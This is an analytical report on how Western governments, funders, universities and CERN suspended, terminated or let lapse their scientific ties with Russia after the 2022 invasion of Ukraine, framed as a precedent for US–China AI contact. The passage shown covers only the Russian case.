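# The severance of Western scientific ties with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and what it predicts for US–China contact on AI

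## Scientific ties between Russia and the West before February 2022

On 24 February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Over the following weeks governments, research funders, universities and laboratories across the West broke off most of their dealings with Russian science. "The West" here means the European Union and its members, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Norway, Switzerland and the other states that imposed sanctions on Russia that year. These bodies mainly cut institutional ties, meaning links between organisations such as contracts, grants, partnerships and memberships. Most left contact between individual researchers alone, and a few joint projects continued. In *The conduct of science in times of war*, the news service Science|Business called the measures unprecedented in the scientific community in their nature and breadth. They are also the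 closest thing to a test case for what a war over Taiwan would do to US–China contact on artificial intelligence.

### How the ties grew after 1991

Most of the ties formed after the Soviet collapse. Russian spending on science plummeted in the 1990s, and thousands of researchers emigrated or gave up their fields, according to Dickie and Afanasieva (2022), *Ukraine conflict hurts Russian science, as West pulls funding*, a Reuters report drawing on interviews with more than two dozen scientists. Wages were meagre and arrived late at the Russian Academy of Sciences, whose institutes did much of the country's research, according to Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), *The influence of geopolitics on research activity and international collaboration in science*. Foreign partners had money and working instruments. From the early 1990s until 2022, the main partners were in the United States, Canada,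 Japan and Western Europe, according to Orlova, head of T-invariant, a media platform for scientists inside and outside Russia, in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* (2026).

Governments then formalised the ties that scientists had started. The EU and Russia signed a science and technology agreement in 2000. In 2006 the EU set out to negotiate "associated country" status for Russia, which would have let Russian teams join EU research programmes on terms much closer to those of EU teams. Those talks failed, but Krasnyak and Ruffini (2025), in *Science Diplomacy and Scientific Sanctions against Russia*, still call the years from 2000 to 2014 a "honeymoon". The Russian government also supported closer ties. In 2013 it launched Project 5top100, which aimed to put five Russian universities into the world's top hundred. The project missed that target,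 but it paid for exchanges and cooperation abroad, and Zhang and colleagues credit it with a very significant influence on international collaboration. Russia was also no longer simply losing researchers to other countries. Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, cites earlier work showing a fairly balanced exchange of scholars between Russia and the rest of the world before the war.

In 2019 Russia still spent only about 1 percent of GDP on research and development, while Germany, Japan and the United States each spent around 3 percent. Adjusted for price differences between countries, Russia spent some $39 billion and the United States $612 billion.

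### Five kinds of tie

The ties differed in what held them in place, and this later mattered a great deal for who could cut them and how fast.

Grants and contracts were the loosest ties, because a funder pays for a project over a few years and can stop paying. At the Northeast Science Station on the Kolyma River in Siberia, Germany's Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry paid staff and maintained the instruments that measure thawing permafrost and escaping methane. *Support for refugee researchers / Joint funding projects with Russia suspended*, from the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's largest research funder, gives the best single figure for scale, putting the foundation's support at more than 300 German-Russian projects and over €110 million in three years. That sum covers only the DFG's own programmes, though Reuters reported it as the contribution of Germany as a whole.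 EU funding was smaller, at €12.6 million to Russian organisations for another 18 projects. Only 0.4 percent of projects in Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that began in 2014, included cooperation with Russia (Olšáková and Robinson, 2022).

Dickie and Afanasieva estimate that the West then suspended tens of millions of dollars of this. The largest items they name are €25 million that Europe had pledged toward an ion collider and a neutron reactor in Russia, and €15 million for work on low-carbon materials and batteries. The DFG's €110 million should not be added to the total, because it covers three years of past funding and the DFG kept paying the German side of its projects. Even counting both sides' contributions, the German programme equalled only about a thousandth of Russia's total research spending each year, but particular groups depended on such funding more than this average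 suggests. Some projects also relied on matching funds, so a stop on one side left the other without its partner's share. The chemist Pavel Troshin had just won Russian state money for his part of a Russian-German solar cell project when the German part stopped.

University partnerships covered student exchange, joint degrees and shared research. In *Consequences for German-Russian Higher Education Cooperation*, the German Rectors' Conference (HRK), the association of German universities, counted 970 partnerships between 214 German institutions and 279 Russian ones. The count does not measure how active each partnership was. Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow founded in 2011 in partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was among the more ambitious collaborations.

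Agreements with international facilities gave Russian scientists access to machines that no single country would build alone, and often gave Russia a role in building them. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had formal ties with Moscow from 1967, and more than 1,100 scientists from Russian institutions were taking part in its experiments in March 2022 (Ambrose, 2022, *Ukraine invasion triggers push to cut science ties with Russia*). Russia was also a major partner in the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany, and a founding member of ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, whose founding agreement has no mechanism for expelling members. Russia also shared hardware in orbit with its partners on the International Space Station.

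Intergovernmental forums, which bring states together around a subject, usually have little money but offer agreed work and access. The clearest case is the Arctic Council, in which Russia and seven Western states cooperate through six expert working groups. It matters to science because about two-thirds of the world's permafrost region lies in Russia, so a climate record without Russian data has a very large gap.

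Co-authorship between individuals needed the least paperwork. The usual measure is the co-publication, a paper whose authors give addresses in two or more countries. According to UNESCO figures cited in the Atlantic Council's *Sanctioning Putin's Ukraine War*, 24 percent of Russian papers from 2017 to 2019 were co-publications, most often with Americans and Germans. Such a tie can depend on one person's career. Dmitry Shchepashchenko, a Russian who studies the world's forests, has worked with an institute in Austria since 2007.

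The strength of these personal links did not follow military alliances. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which NATO members in northern Europe collaborated more intensely with Russia than with the United States. Intensity here is relative, so this does not mean that they wrote more papers with Russians. Zhang and colleagues' own measure compares a partner's share of one country's joint papers with that partner's share of joint papers elsewhere, which removes the advantage of size. Russia's scientific relationship with Germany and the United States was large before 2022, but by this measure it had been weakening for years, while Russia's links with China and India grew stronger.

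### The Crimean precedent

Russia had attacked Ukraine before. In March 2014 it annexed the Crimean peninsula, and the United States and the EU responded with sanctions.

American agencies cut some scientific contact. NASA cut contact with its Russian counterparts except on the space station, which its astronauts could then reach only on Russian rockets. It barred staff from travelling to Russia or emailing colleagues there. The Energy Department indefinitely suspended peaceful nuclear projects with Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. Senior Moscow physicists also complained that Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York had shut Russians out, according to The Moscow Times' *US Sanctions Against Russian Scientists Punish Entire Scientific Community* (2014). These losses affected a small part of the scientific exchange between the two countries. About 6,700 Russian researchers had travelled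 to the United States the year before.

The EU deliberately kept science out of its sanctions on Russia. Carlos Moedas, then its research commissioner, told an audience in Washington in June 2015 that research was "one area where we have endeavoured to maintain our strong connection", as reported in Science|Business' *EU will maintain scientific ties with Russia despite escalating tensions* (2015). European governments stopped selling advanced equipment to Russian defence and energy firms, but Russian teams could still join Horizon 2020, and Europe's ExoMars mission kept its Russian launcher and instruments. Russian participation in the EU programme fell, which may be due to a new rule requiring Russia to provide its own funding.

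Institutional ties between Russian and European science continued after Crimea, but joint research suffered, so Dickie and Afanasieva overstate the case when they write that scientific camaraderie continued "uninterrupted". In *Geopolitical conflicts, sanctions and international knowledge flows*, Makkonen and Mitze (2023) studied co-publications among 35 countries from 1995 to 2018. They used a gravity model, a standard tool from trade economics that predicts the flow between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. They estimate that the sanctions and Russia's counter-sanctions lowered EU-Russia co-publication intensity by at least 15 percent relative to the model's prediction, and that the effect grew over time. They attribute the drop partly to worries about dual-use technology (civilian technology with military applications) and partly to growing resentment.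 Joint research can therefore shrink even when sanctions don't cover it.

Hardly anyone could see this at the time. Six years after the first sanctions, Dezhina's *Have Sanctions Changed Russian Science?* (2020) found no reliable data on whether they had significantly affected Russian scientists, and Makkonen and Mitze released a first version of their paper only in December 2021. *War and Peace* (2017), a count based on the Scopus database, found no significant change in the first years even in papers that Ukrainians and Russians wrote together with colleagues from third countries. It also notes that papers from 2014 and 2015 mostly reported work finished before the fighting, a caveat that applies to all such data.

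By early 2022 there were good reasons to expect scientific ties to survive another crisis. The EU had renewed its science agreement with Russia in 2019, five years after the annexation of Crimea. In early 2021 Russia still ranked as an attractive and especially important partner for German research, according to *Russland am Abgrund* (Renkes, 2022). Pierre-Bruno Ruffini, a former science attaché at the French embassy in Moscow, had told Science|Business in 2015 that relationships between scientists of countries in conflict "generally keep on going", and the Cold War seemed to support his view. Mutual dependence was another reason to expect ties to last. "Dependency on each other, of course, creates also stability," said Josef Aschbacher, the head of the European Space Agency, although by then he was explaining what the agency had lost (Leicester, 2022, *Without Russia, science going solo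 on world's woes, dreams*). Troshin, the chemist, told Reuters that he would never have expected such a break.

In hindsight, this expectation had a clear weakness, because no law had protected science in 2014. Politicians had chosen to exempt it when responding to a far smaller use of force, and they could choose differently.

### The invasion and the state of the war in December 2026

Russian forces attacked from the north, east and south, using Belarus as a staging ground. They failed to take Kyiv, but in less than a month they held about 160,000 square kilometres, or 27 percent of Ukraine. Ukrainian counter-attacks had reduced this to 17 or 18 percent by the first anniversary of the invasion. Russia has since won back a little territory with heavy losses and holds 19 to 20 percent, with almost no change during 2026. These figures come from two American research groups, as reported by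 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *俄控制乌克兰领土降至20%* (2026). In November 2026 Russia gained less than 20 square kilometres, the Slovak broadcaster ta3 reported in *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026), citing the news agency AFP.

The war continues. CIA director John Ratcliffe described "virtually a strategic stalemate" in early December, according to Culverwell (2026), in *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*. Ukraine says it would accept a ceasefire along the present front line, while Moscow demands parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions that its army has not managed to capture. American-brokered talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough, and as of 4 December the parties had set no date for another round, as Fenbert (2026) reported in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*. Russian missiles and drones were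 hitting Kyiv daily that week. In October, six of Europe's leading research organisations jointly condemned Russia's 28 September attacks on Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, according to CNRS's *The G6 Condemns the Attacks on the National Academy of Sciences* (2026). Anything Western institutions suspended in 2022 until the end of the war has now been suspended for more than four and a half years.

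### Suspension, termination and non-renewal

Suspending an agreement stops activity under it but leaves the agreement in place, so the parties can resume without negotiating a new one. The DFG chose suspension when it stopped financing the Russian side of its projects "until further notice". Termination is a decision to end the agreement. MIT terminated its partnership with Skoltech, so the two would have to negotiate a new agreement to work together again. Non-renewal means letting a fixed-term agreement expire, as CERN did in 2024.

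Cooperation ends whether an agreement is terminated or allowed to expire. Termination requires those who want a break to win a decision for it, while a fixed-term agreement expires unless those who want to continue win a decision to renew it. The expiry date, set years earlier for unrelated reasons, can therefore determine when the argument over continuing takes place.

The form of a break also determines who has to agree before a tie can resume. In March 2022 the European Commission suspended payments to Russian organisations under existing research contracts, a step it could in principle have reversed on its own. In April the EU's fifth sanctions package banned support for Russian state-owned bodies and ended their part in Horizon 2020 projects, as Orlova sets out. Those bodies can now return only if the member states first change sanctions law. Public statements often blur these distinctions.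 The HRK's notice announces that German universities are "suspending" cooperation, then lists the "termination" of joint projects, exchanges and degree programmes among the measures.

Even a true suspension is harder to reverse than it looks. Krasnyak and Ruffini, who criticize the measures in a Moscow journal, observe that Western governments do not agree on the conditions for lifting them, so a suspension "until further notice" has no agreed event that would end it. Meanwhile, people and equipment move to other projects. Within weeks of the invasion, an EU-funded project redirected neutron detectors meant for the planned Russian reactor to a facility in Lund, Sweden. The Max Planck Society expected the freeze to interrupt measurements at the station on the Kolyma, which had been continuous since 2013. Any readings missed there cannot be recovered, even if funding later restarts the instruments.

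## How governments, funders and universities cut ties in 2022

Grants, contracts and university partnerships were the first ties to end, most of them within about six weeks of the invasion, because the institutions involved could act alone and quickly. MIT, for example, ended its Russian partnership more than three months before the US government had a policy on scientific ties with Russia.

### The day after the invasion

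On Friday 25 February, MIT notified Skoltech that it was exercising its right to terminate their joint programme. According to MIT's notice on the programme's old website, MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, made the decision with senior colleagues. Reif (2022), in *Responding to the tragedy in Ukraine*, recalls that the Russian government invited MIT to collaborate in 2011, while Washington was trying to "reset" its relations with Moscow, and that MIT consulted the State Department. The programme continued after Russia annexed Crimea, and in 2019 MIT approved a five-year extension despite outside criticism, according to Times Higher Education's *MIT ends Skoltech partnership over Ukraine war*.

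According to AP's *MIT severs ties with Russian school after Ukraine invasion*, MIT's break with Skoltech affected 21 of its faculty members and 38 of its students and researchers, and Skoltech counted nine joint projects in progress. MIT's president, Rafael Reif, promised that the students could finish their research and degree work and that MIT would help postdocs move to other projects.

Germany acted on the same day and on a much larger scale. Its research ministry, the BMBF, froze all current and planned activities with Russia, though it acknowledged in *Successful projects with the Russian Federation and Belarus* (2022) that the cooperation served both countries. Ten leading science organisations, including the DFG, the Max Planck Society and the HRK, issued a joint statement as the Alliance of Science Organisations in Germany (2022). They recommended freezing cooperation with Russian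 state institutions and companies "with immediate effect until further notice", and called for no German research money to benefit Russia, no joint events and no new projects. Formally this was only a recommendation, and each member organisation had to decide for itself, although Scientific American's *Global Science Community Condemns Russian Invasion of Ukraine* describes it as a decision to freeze all scientific cooperation.

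The funders among them followed it closely. The following week the DFG banned any exchange of data, samples, equipment or research material within its German-Russian projects. It also stopped joint events, refused new proposals and halted ongoing reviews. According to instructions that Goethe University Frankfurt passed on to its researchers, German project leaders kept their own funding and could decide whether to continue without their Russian partners. For some projects the ban on exchanging data and samples probably mattered more than the money, since a German team could keep its salaries and still lose the Russian material it was supposed to study. The German Academic Exchange Service, which funds study abroad, stopped taking applications for scholarships to Russia and withheld money even from Germans it had already selected, the HRK notes.

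More detailed rules followed on 17 March in BMBF's *Sprachregelung zur weiteren Zusammenarbeit mit Russland und Belarus* (2022), a set of press lines for officials. The ministry had asked universities to suspend their agreements with Russian partners, but left the final decision to them because German law protects academic freedom. It was strictest about work that could transfer technology or know-how. German teams could keep their funding only for research they did in Germany that involved no such transfer. The ministry made exceptions for nuclear safety, where it judged that excluding Russia was not in Germany's interest, and for two large facilities based on international treaties, the European XFEL and the FAIR particle accelerator.

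### Governments that asked universities to follow

Denmark followed the more common sequence, in which a minister asked and universities decided. On 1 March, Jesper Petersen, the minister for higher education and science, called on all institutions to suspend education, research and innovation cooperation with institutions in Russia and Belarus, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Call to suspend cooperation with Russia and Belarus*. The country's eight universities agreed the same day. Their rectors stopped student and staff exchanges and barred their researchers from attending scientific conferences in either country, according to Universities Denmark's *Danish universities suspend cooperation with Russia and Belarus* (2022). The minister's published call does not mention a conference ban.

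Requests elsewhere varied in scope. Dutch universities and funders put partnerships, events and peer review on hold after an urgent appeal from their ministry, according to Times Higher Education's *Dutch universities freeze Russia relations over Ukraine war* (2022). Finland's education ministry recommended on 9 March that universities refrain from all cooperation with Russian partner organisations, the Russian state news agency TASS reported. The Swedish government held that contact with Russian and Belarusian state institutions must cease, according to IEU Monitoring.

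Canada imposed looser restrictions. It told its science agencies not to start new collaborations and to block funding for work that could further the interests of Vladimir Putin's regime, but it let contact between individuals continue, as Ambrose reported in March.

### The EU: from frozen payments to sanctions law

On 1 March almost every member of the European Parliament backed a resolution to block research funding for cooperation with Russia, according to Research Professional News' *Ukraine*. The next day Mariya Gabriel, the EU's research commissioner, announced that the European Commission would start no further projects with Russian organisations. The Commission also suspended payments under existing contracts and paused four new grant agreements involving Russian partners.

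This first step could do little, because most of the Russian organisations involved received no EU money. The European Commission's *Commission suspends cooperation with Russia on research and innovation* (2022) reports that 78 Russian organisations were taking part in 86 active Horizon 2020 projects. Only 29 of them shared the €12.6 million in EU funding, and the other 49 had no EU payments to lose. Most of the money behind Russian participation came from elsewhere. *EU-Russia cooperation in research and innovation*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that Russian participants in Horizon 2020 had received €14 million from the EU and more than €47 million from Russian domestic programmes and other sources.

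In the second step, the Commission removed the Russian partners themselves. On 8 April, after the discovery of mass killings in towns near Kyiv, member states agreed on the fifth sanctions package. Gabriel told her staff the same day to terminate the grant agreements with Russian public bodies, as Science|Business reported in *EU commissioner announces new research sanctions for Russia* (2022). The sanctions clause bans "direct or indirect support" to any organisation in Russia that is more than 50 percent publicly owned or under public control. On that basis the Commission ended 117 Russian participations in running Horizon 2020 projects, according to *Informal COMPET Prague Lunch Debate*, a discussion paper for EU ministers. That figure counts an organisation once for each project it took part in. Research Professional News' *EU funding freeze for Russian public bodies* gives a much smaller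 number for the April step, 18 projects, which matches the Commission's earlier count of projects where Russian partners had EU money.

The sanctions clause did not cover private Russian organisations, so the Commission used the rules of Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, to bar new contracts with any legal entity in Russia, public or private. It allowed exceptions only case by case, for purposes such as humanitarian aid or support for civil society.

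The clause applies to the national programmes of member states as well as to EU funds. German, Danish and Dutch funders chose in March to stop paying Russian state institutes, and from April the law required them to. Since then the DFG has not been free to resume these payments on its own, although its announcement still describes a suspension.

### Britain and the United States

The UK's science minister, George Freeman, ordered a rapid review of Russian beneficiaries of British research money on 27 February. In early March UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, paused all payments to grants with potential Russian partners. The pause covered almost 50 grants worth tens of millions of pounds, in fields from nuclear fusion to animal genetics, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI suspends funding for Russia-linked projects* (2022). Unlike the DFG, UKRI also paused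 the British share of the funding.

A narrower policy followed on 27 March, when the UK government suspended publicly funded collaborations with Russian universities and with companies "of strategic benefit to the Russian state", according to its *Research and innovation sanctions on Russia and support for Ukraine* (2022). It said it would not fund new joint projects, and it broke off the dialogue between its science network in Russia and the Russian government. Universities could decide for themselves about work that had no public funding. In a letter, Freeman and Donelan (2022) asked universities to review their Russian partnerships and said they expected universities to revoke honorary degrees held by sanctioned Russians. The universities' association had already opposed "blanket academic boycotts", and its members responded in different ways. Warwick looked for contracts it could terminate.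 Cambridge found that its central administration had no formal links to Russian institutions and that its departments had three memorandums of understanding, according to the university's *Statement on funding related to Russia and Ukraine*.

The United States acted last and cut ties most gradually. Under the White House's *Guidance on Scientific and Technological Cooperation with the Russian Federation* (2022), issued on 11 June, federal agencies were to "wind down" their relationships with research institutions affiliated with the Russian government. Projects that had started before the invasion could be completed, but agencies were not to begin new ones in the affected fields. Agencies were also to limit contact with the heads of these institutions and with anyone who had publicly supported the invasion. Private universities could decide for themselves.

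The US government had little research money to withdraw. The National Science Foundation, a large funder of basic research, generally did not pay Russian institutions directly, its spokesperson told Ambrose for *US Restricts Science Collaborations with Russia* (2022). Under a handful of its grants, American institutions passed money to Russian ones, often to pay field technicians.

These policies affected teams in the middle of joint projects very differently. An American team could finish the work with its Russian partner. A German team kept its own funding but could no longer exchange data with its partner, and a team in a Horizon 2020 project lost its Russian partner if that partner was a public body. A British team initially lost its own funding as well.

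### Why these ties went first

A funder or university could cut these ties on its own. MIT only had to give notice, and the DFG only had to stop paying. The US and German governments were much more cautious where a treaty bound them. The United States kept working with Russia in ITER, which cannot expel a member, and the German ministry promised to meet its obligations to the XFEL and FAIR even as it tried to isolate the Russian government "to the greatest possible extent".

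Either side could also quickly shut down the parts of shared equipment that it controlled. In the first weeks of the war, Germany switched off its telescope on Spektr-RG, a joint Russian-German space observatory that had taken years to build (T-invariant, 2026). It did not need Russia's consent because the instrument was German.

The institutions that cut ties also had little money at stake. Russian participants received €14 million from Horizon 2020, less than 0.02 percent of its budget of nearly €80 billion. The losses fell mainly on the research teams. In the frozen British projects, the Russian contribution was mostly small in money but "more substantial in expertise and equipment", according to a Financial Times report that Times Higher Education quotes. Germany is the best evidence that a large scientific loss did not prevent a quick decision. It was Russia's second-biggest partner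 in jointly written papers, yet it was the first country to announce scientific sanctions, as Science|Business reported in *Germany sets out new details of scientific sanctions against Russia* (2022).

### The line between institutions and individuals

Nearly all these bodies said they were cutting ties with the Russian state and its institutions, not targeting individual scientists. They had some reason to separate the two, since the heads of more than 200 Russian universities signed a letter supporting the war, while more than 5,000 Russian scientists and science journalists signed one against it. Ukrainian scientists largely rejected the distinction and called for a complete boycott.

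Some programmes clearly distinguished between Russian institutions and individual Russians. Russian public bodies could no longer take part in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the EU's scheme for training and exchanging researchers, but individual Russians could still apply for its fellowships and for European Research Council grants. The Commission would check their names against the EU sanctions list. Russian students remained eligible for Erasmus+ exchanges. The DFG opened its support for refugee researchers to Russians who had to flee.

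The line was much harder to apply to scientists who stayed in Russia, because most institutions there belong to the state. The American guidance covers government-affiliated institutions and "individuals who continue to be employed by" them. Under that wording, a physicist at a state institute who privately opposed the war was treated the same as the institute unless they changed jobs. MIT's decision had a similar effect, because Skoltech's teachers included the biologist Mikhail Gelfand, an organiser of the Russian scientists' anti-war letter.

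Some activities are both individual and institutional. Researchers attend conferences as individuals but usually on their employer's time and money, and the Danish rectors treated this as institutional cooperation. Copenhagen Business School's acting president signed the rectors' statement, but the school took the suspension to mean "formal institutional collaborations, i.e. between university heads", which for the school meant mainly agreements with three universities, according to *CBS supports the people of Ukraine*. Stockholm University's president, Astrid Söderbergh Widding, halted cooperation with Russian universities but urged staff to keep up individual collaborations, according to Research Professional News' *Denmark, Norway and Sweden condemn invasion of Ukraine*.

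Employers could also discourage contact that no rule forbade. Gelfand still worked with a former student in Germany. In the first week of the war he told Nature, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that her superiors had strongly discouraged her from any contact with Russian scientists. He believed the same was happening in many places. This is one person's account, but the German ministry had not yet explained in detail what its freeze covered, so a cautious manager had good reason to interpret it broadly.

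A recent Czech case shows the opposite problem, in which personal contact keeps institutions linked even after contracts are suspended. In March 2022 the rector of the Czech Technical University in Prague suspended research contracts with Russian and Belarusian institutions. He also banned research funding and research trips there, and the hosting of scientists from either country. Hrubeš (2026), in *Pod články vědců ČVUT jsou podepsaní i Rusové z ústavů*, examined four papers from 2025 and 2026 that the university's physicists had written with Russians. The co-authors included staff of institutes whose assets the EU had frozen, and one worked at a Rosatom institute. None of the bans Hrubeš lists mentions co-authorship, so it is unclear whether the physicists broke the order. The university said it would look into the matter. Four papers are too few to show how common such collaboration is.

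### What still stands in December 2026

Most of the measures either have no end date or last until the war ends. The table shows who would have to act to reverse each one and the latest evidence of whether it still applies.

| Measure | Who could reverse it | Latest sign of its status |
|---|---|---|
| MIT's exit from Skoltech | MIT and Skoltech, through a new agreement | Ended. MIT keeps the programme's website only as a historical record |
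| German freeze | Each funder or university, within the limits of EU sanctions | In late 2024 the BMBF called resumption "inconceivable" while the war continues. The HRK still had its suspension notice online in July 2026 |
| Danish suspension | The universities, within the same limits | The minister's call and the rectors' statement give no end date |
| EU exclusion | Member states for public bodies, the Commission for private ones | Russia was still outside Horizon Europe in 2025, and EU sanctions remained in force in November 2026 |
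| UK suspension | The government and UKRI | UKRI's policy, last updated in August 2023, was still online in August 2026 |
| US wind-down | The White House | Uncertain. The guidance is now on an archive of the Biden White House website |

Funding may have resumed for many of the British teams that the pause affected. UKRI had frozen almost 50 grants, but when it reviewed all its Russia-related projects a year later, in February 2023, it found that the number of grants affected was "very small", according to *UK Research and Innovation’s response to the Russian government’s invasion of Ukraine*. Some teams therefore probably got their money back, perhaps after dropping their Russian partners. UKRI declined to give details.

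Slovakia has come closest to reopening an official tie. Its joint commission with Russia on economic, scientific and technical cooperation met in Moscow on 26 October 2026, co-chaired by the Slovak foreign minister, Juraj Blanár. According to Sputnik's *俄教育部长：俄罗斯与斯洛伐克就深化企业家合作、恢复文化交流的问题达成一致* (2026), Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, said afterwards that Russia was ready to restore cooperation gradually and saw the same willingness in Slovakia. The two sides agreed on more active working groups, cultural exchange and business contacts. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in showing that Russia's isolation is ending, and even its report names no research project. As an EU member, Slovakia still cannot fund a Russian state institute through its national programmes.

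In July 2026, by contrast, the Pentagon put 33 Russian universities and research institutes, including Moscow State University and the Higher School of Economics, on a list of national security threats, according to RT's *Американист Дудаков* (2026), another Russian state source. Malek Dudakov, the Russian political scientist RT quotes, saw the listing as an attempt to stop American researchers from working with Russian universities, and noted that Washington had earlier taken similar steps against Chinese institutions.

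## CERN: ending cooperation by letting agreements expire

Research funders could act alone, but CERN needed the votes of two-thirds of its member states to break with Russia. Its cooperation agreement with Russia ran until late 2024. CERN ended formal cooperation two years and nine months after the invasion, and it still works with one institute located in Russia.

### How CERN decides, and what Russia was to it

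European states founded CERN in 1954, and its convention rules out work for military purposes. Its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), smashes particles together inside four large detectors. CERN has about 3,000 employees, but some 17,000 visiting scientists from 110 countries work on its experiments, most of them from laboratories elsewhere, according to The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024).

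The CERN Council, in which each member state has two delegates and one vote, takes all the important decisions. Most need only a simple majority, according to CERN's *Our Governance*, although the Council tries to get close to unanimity. The decisions to suspend and end Russia's participation needed votes from two-thirds of all member states, or 16 of the 23, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

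Russia was never a member of CERN. As an observer it paid nothing into CERN's general budget and had no vote, but Russian institutes contributed money, equipment and staff to the experiments. Russia applied for associate membership in 2012, which would have cost about €10 million a year, but withdrew the application in 2018, according to T-invariant's *Window to the West* (2024). The Russian foreign ministry noted in TASS's *Russia-CERN cooperation agreement terminated on December 1* (2024) that the two sides signed an updated cooperation agreement in April 2019.

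That agreement ran for five years and then renewed automatically for another five unless one side gave written notice at least six months beforehand, according to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022). Those who wanted to end it therefore had to win a vote.

### Suspension, then a statement of intent

At an emergency session on 8 March 2022, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions "until further notice". CERN (2022) explained in the resolution that aggression ran against its values and that all 23 member states had just voted at the United Nations to deplore the invasion. Ukraine had also been an associate member of CERN since 2016. The Council acknowledged the many Russians in the CERN community who rejected the war. Losing observer status had little effect on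 Russia, since observers have no vote, and existing projects continued.

The measures of 25 March had more effect. The Council endorsed the decision of CERN's management, which had already stopped exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia. It also condemned the Russian institutes that had publicly supported the invasion, cancelled or suspended joint events, and withdrew CERN scientists from Russian scientific committees. Finally, it stopped granting new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes contracts of association, which give visiting researchers their formal standing at CERN. The Russian groups could no longer replace members who left, so they could only shrink.

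In March the Council had also considered suspending the cooperation agreements themselves, but it postponed the decision until June and asked for a fuller analysis of the consequences. On 16 June it left Russia's agreement in force. It declared only that it "intends to terminate" the agreement when it expired and that it would keep watching events in Ukraine.

After the Council's statement of intent in June 2022, Russians who already had CERN passes kept working there, and the agreement would have renewed automatically if the Council had done nothing more. Some later reports nonetheless treat the statement as the break itself. *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024), an AFP report in Dawn, says the Council agreed that June to end cooperation, and *Concerning CERN* (2024), a T-invariant investigation republished by Meduza, describes a shift to "a complete halt".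 The Council was hoping for a quick end to the war, according to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024). A statement of intent suited that hope because it showed disapproval immediately without binding anyone.

### The dispute over author lists

Meanwhile, the experiments could not agree on how to publish. A paper from a large LHC experiment lists the whole collaboration as authors, each with an institute. Russian physicists had helped build and run the detectors, which by the field's customs entitled them to authorship. But listing their institutes would have put the other authors' names beside institutes that had endorsed the invasion. After the war began, the big CERN experiments put all their publications on hold, according to *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023), a paper from the Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists who oppose the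 restrictions.

The four large LHC experiments decided how to list physicists from Russian and Belarusian institutes in February 2023, after their governing boards voted on three options. *Author list in publications* (Parsamyan and Tessarotto, 2023), a set of slides for a smaller CERN experiment called COMPASS, reproduces the text they chose. These physicists sign with their names and ORCID, a personal identification number for researchers. The paper gives their affiliation as an institute "covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN", without naming it. The journal receives the full list of institutes but does not publish it. The papers no longer acknowledge Russian funding agencies, although an experiment's managers will certify an agency's or institute's contribution on request.

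The compromise distinguished between individuals and institutions, as the funders had, by crediting physicists but not their employers. Two other large particle physics experiments, Belle II in Japan and BaBar in the United States, replaced every author's affiliation with an ORCID number so that nobody was singled out. Both solutions hide Russian addresses from anyone who counts a country's papers by the institutes listed on them.

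### The vote of December 2023

The war continued, and in the summer of 2023 the Council's members asked CERN's management for the facts they needed to decide. According to The Geneva Observer, which relied on more than a dozen mostly anonymous sources, management told them in August that about 850 Russian and Belarusian scientists were still working with CERN. Management considered 55 of them "mission critical" for running the LHC. CERN had also identified about 100 cases as potential "security problems", a term the sources would not explain.

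On 6 October the Council postponed its decision to 15 December. This was shortly before CERN's late-December deadline for giving notice to Belarus, whose agreement was due to expire on 27 June 2024. The Geneva Observer links the new date to the deadline for Russia, but CERN had until the end of May to give Russia notice. The Council dealt with both countries together, so the expiry date of Belarus's agreement probably determined when it voted on Russia, even though Belarus had very few scientists at CERN.

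In the secret ballot on 15 December, 17 states voted to end the agreements, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. No state is known to have voted against. The Geneva Observer calls the majority "overwhelming", but the motion needed two-thirds and would have failed if two more states had abstained.

*CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (World Nuclear News, 2024) quotes the resolution, which ended the cooperation agreement and every memorandum that let Russian institutes take part in experiments. The resolution did not affect Russian nationals who worked for institutes elsewhere. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable". Cooperation ended with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024, as CERN (2023) had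 announced.

### How many scientists it affected

Published figures range from about 1,000 to under 350, because they come from different dates and cover different groups. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) and Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* give two more.

| Date | Number | Group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | About 1,000 | Scientists from institutes in Russia, several hundred of them from JINR | Physics Today |
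| August 2023 | About 850 | Russian and Belarusian scientists | The Geneva Observer |
| December 2023 | About 500 | Russian and Belarusian scientists | The Geneva Observer |
| Mid-2024 | Over 400 | Researchers affected by the end of cooperation | Swissinfo |
| September 2024 | Under 500 | Scientists at Russian institutes | Dawn |
| November 2024 | Under 350 | Scientists at Russian institutes | The Swiss Times |

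CERN gave the last two figures to news agencies, two months apart. Both are upper limits, so they do not show that 150 people left in those two months. The true number was certainly falling, though, because people were moving to other employers or dropping out, and CERN admitted no newcomers. The pre-war figure also includes the staff of JINR, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, which has its own agreement with CERN and which the December vote did not cover. Comparing 1,000 with 350 therefore exaggerates the decline.

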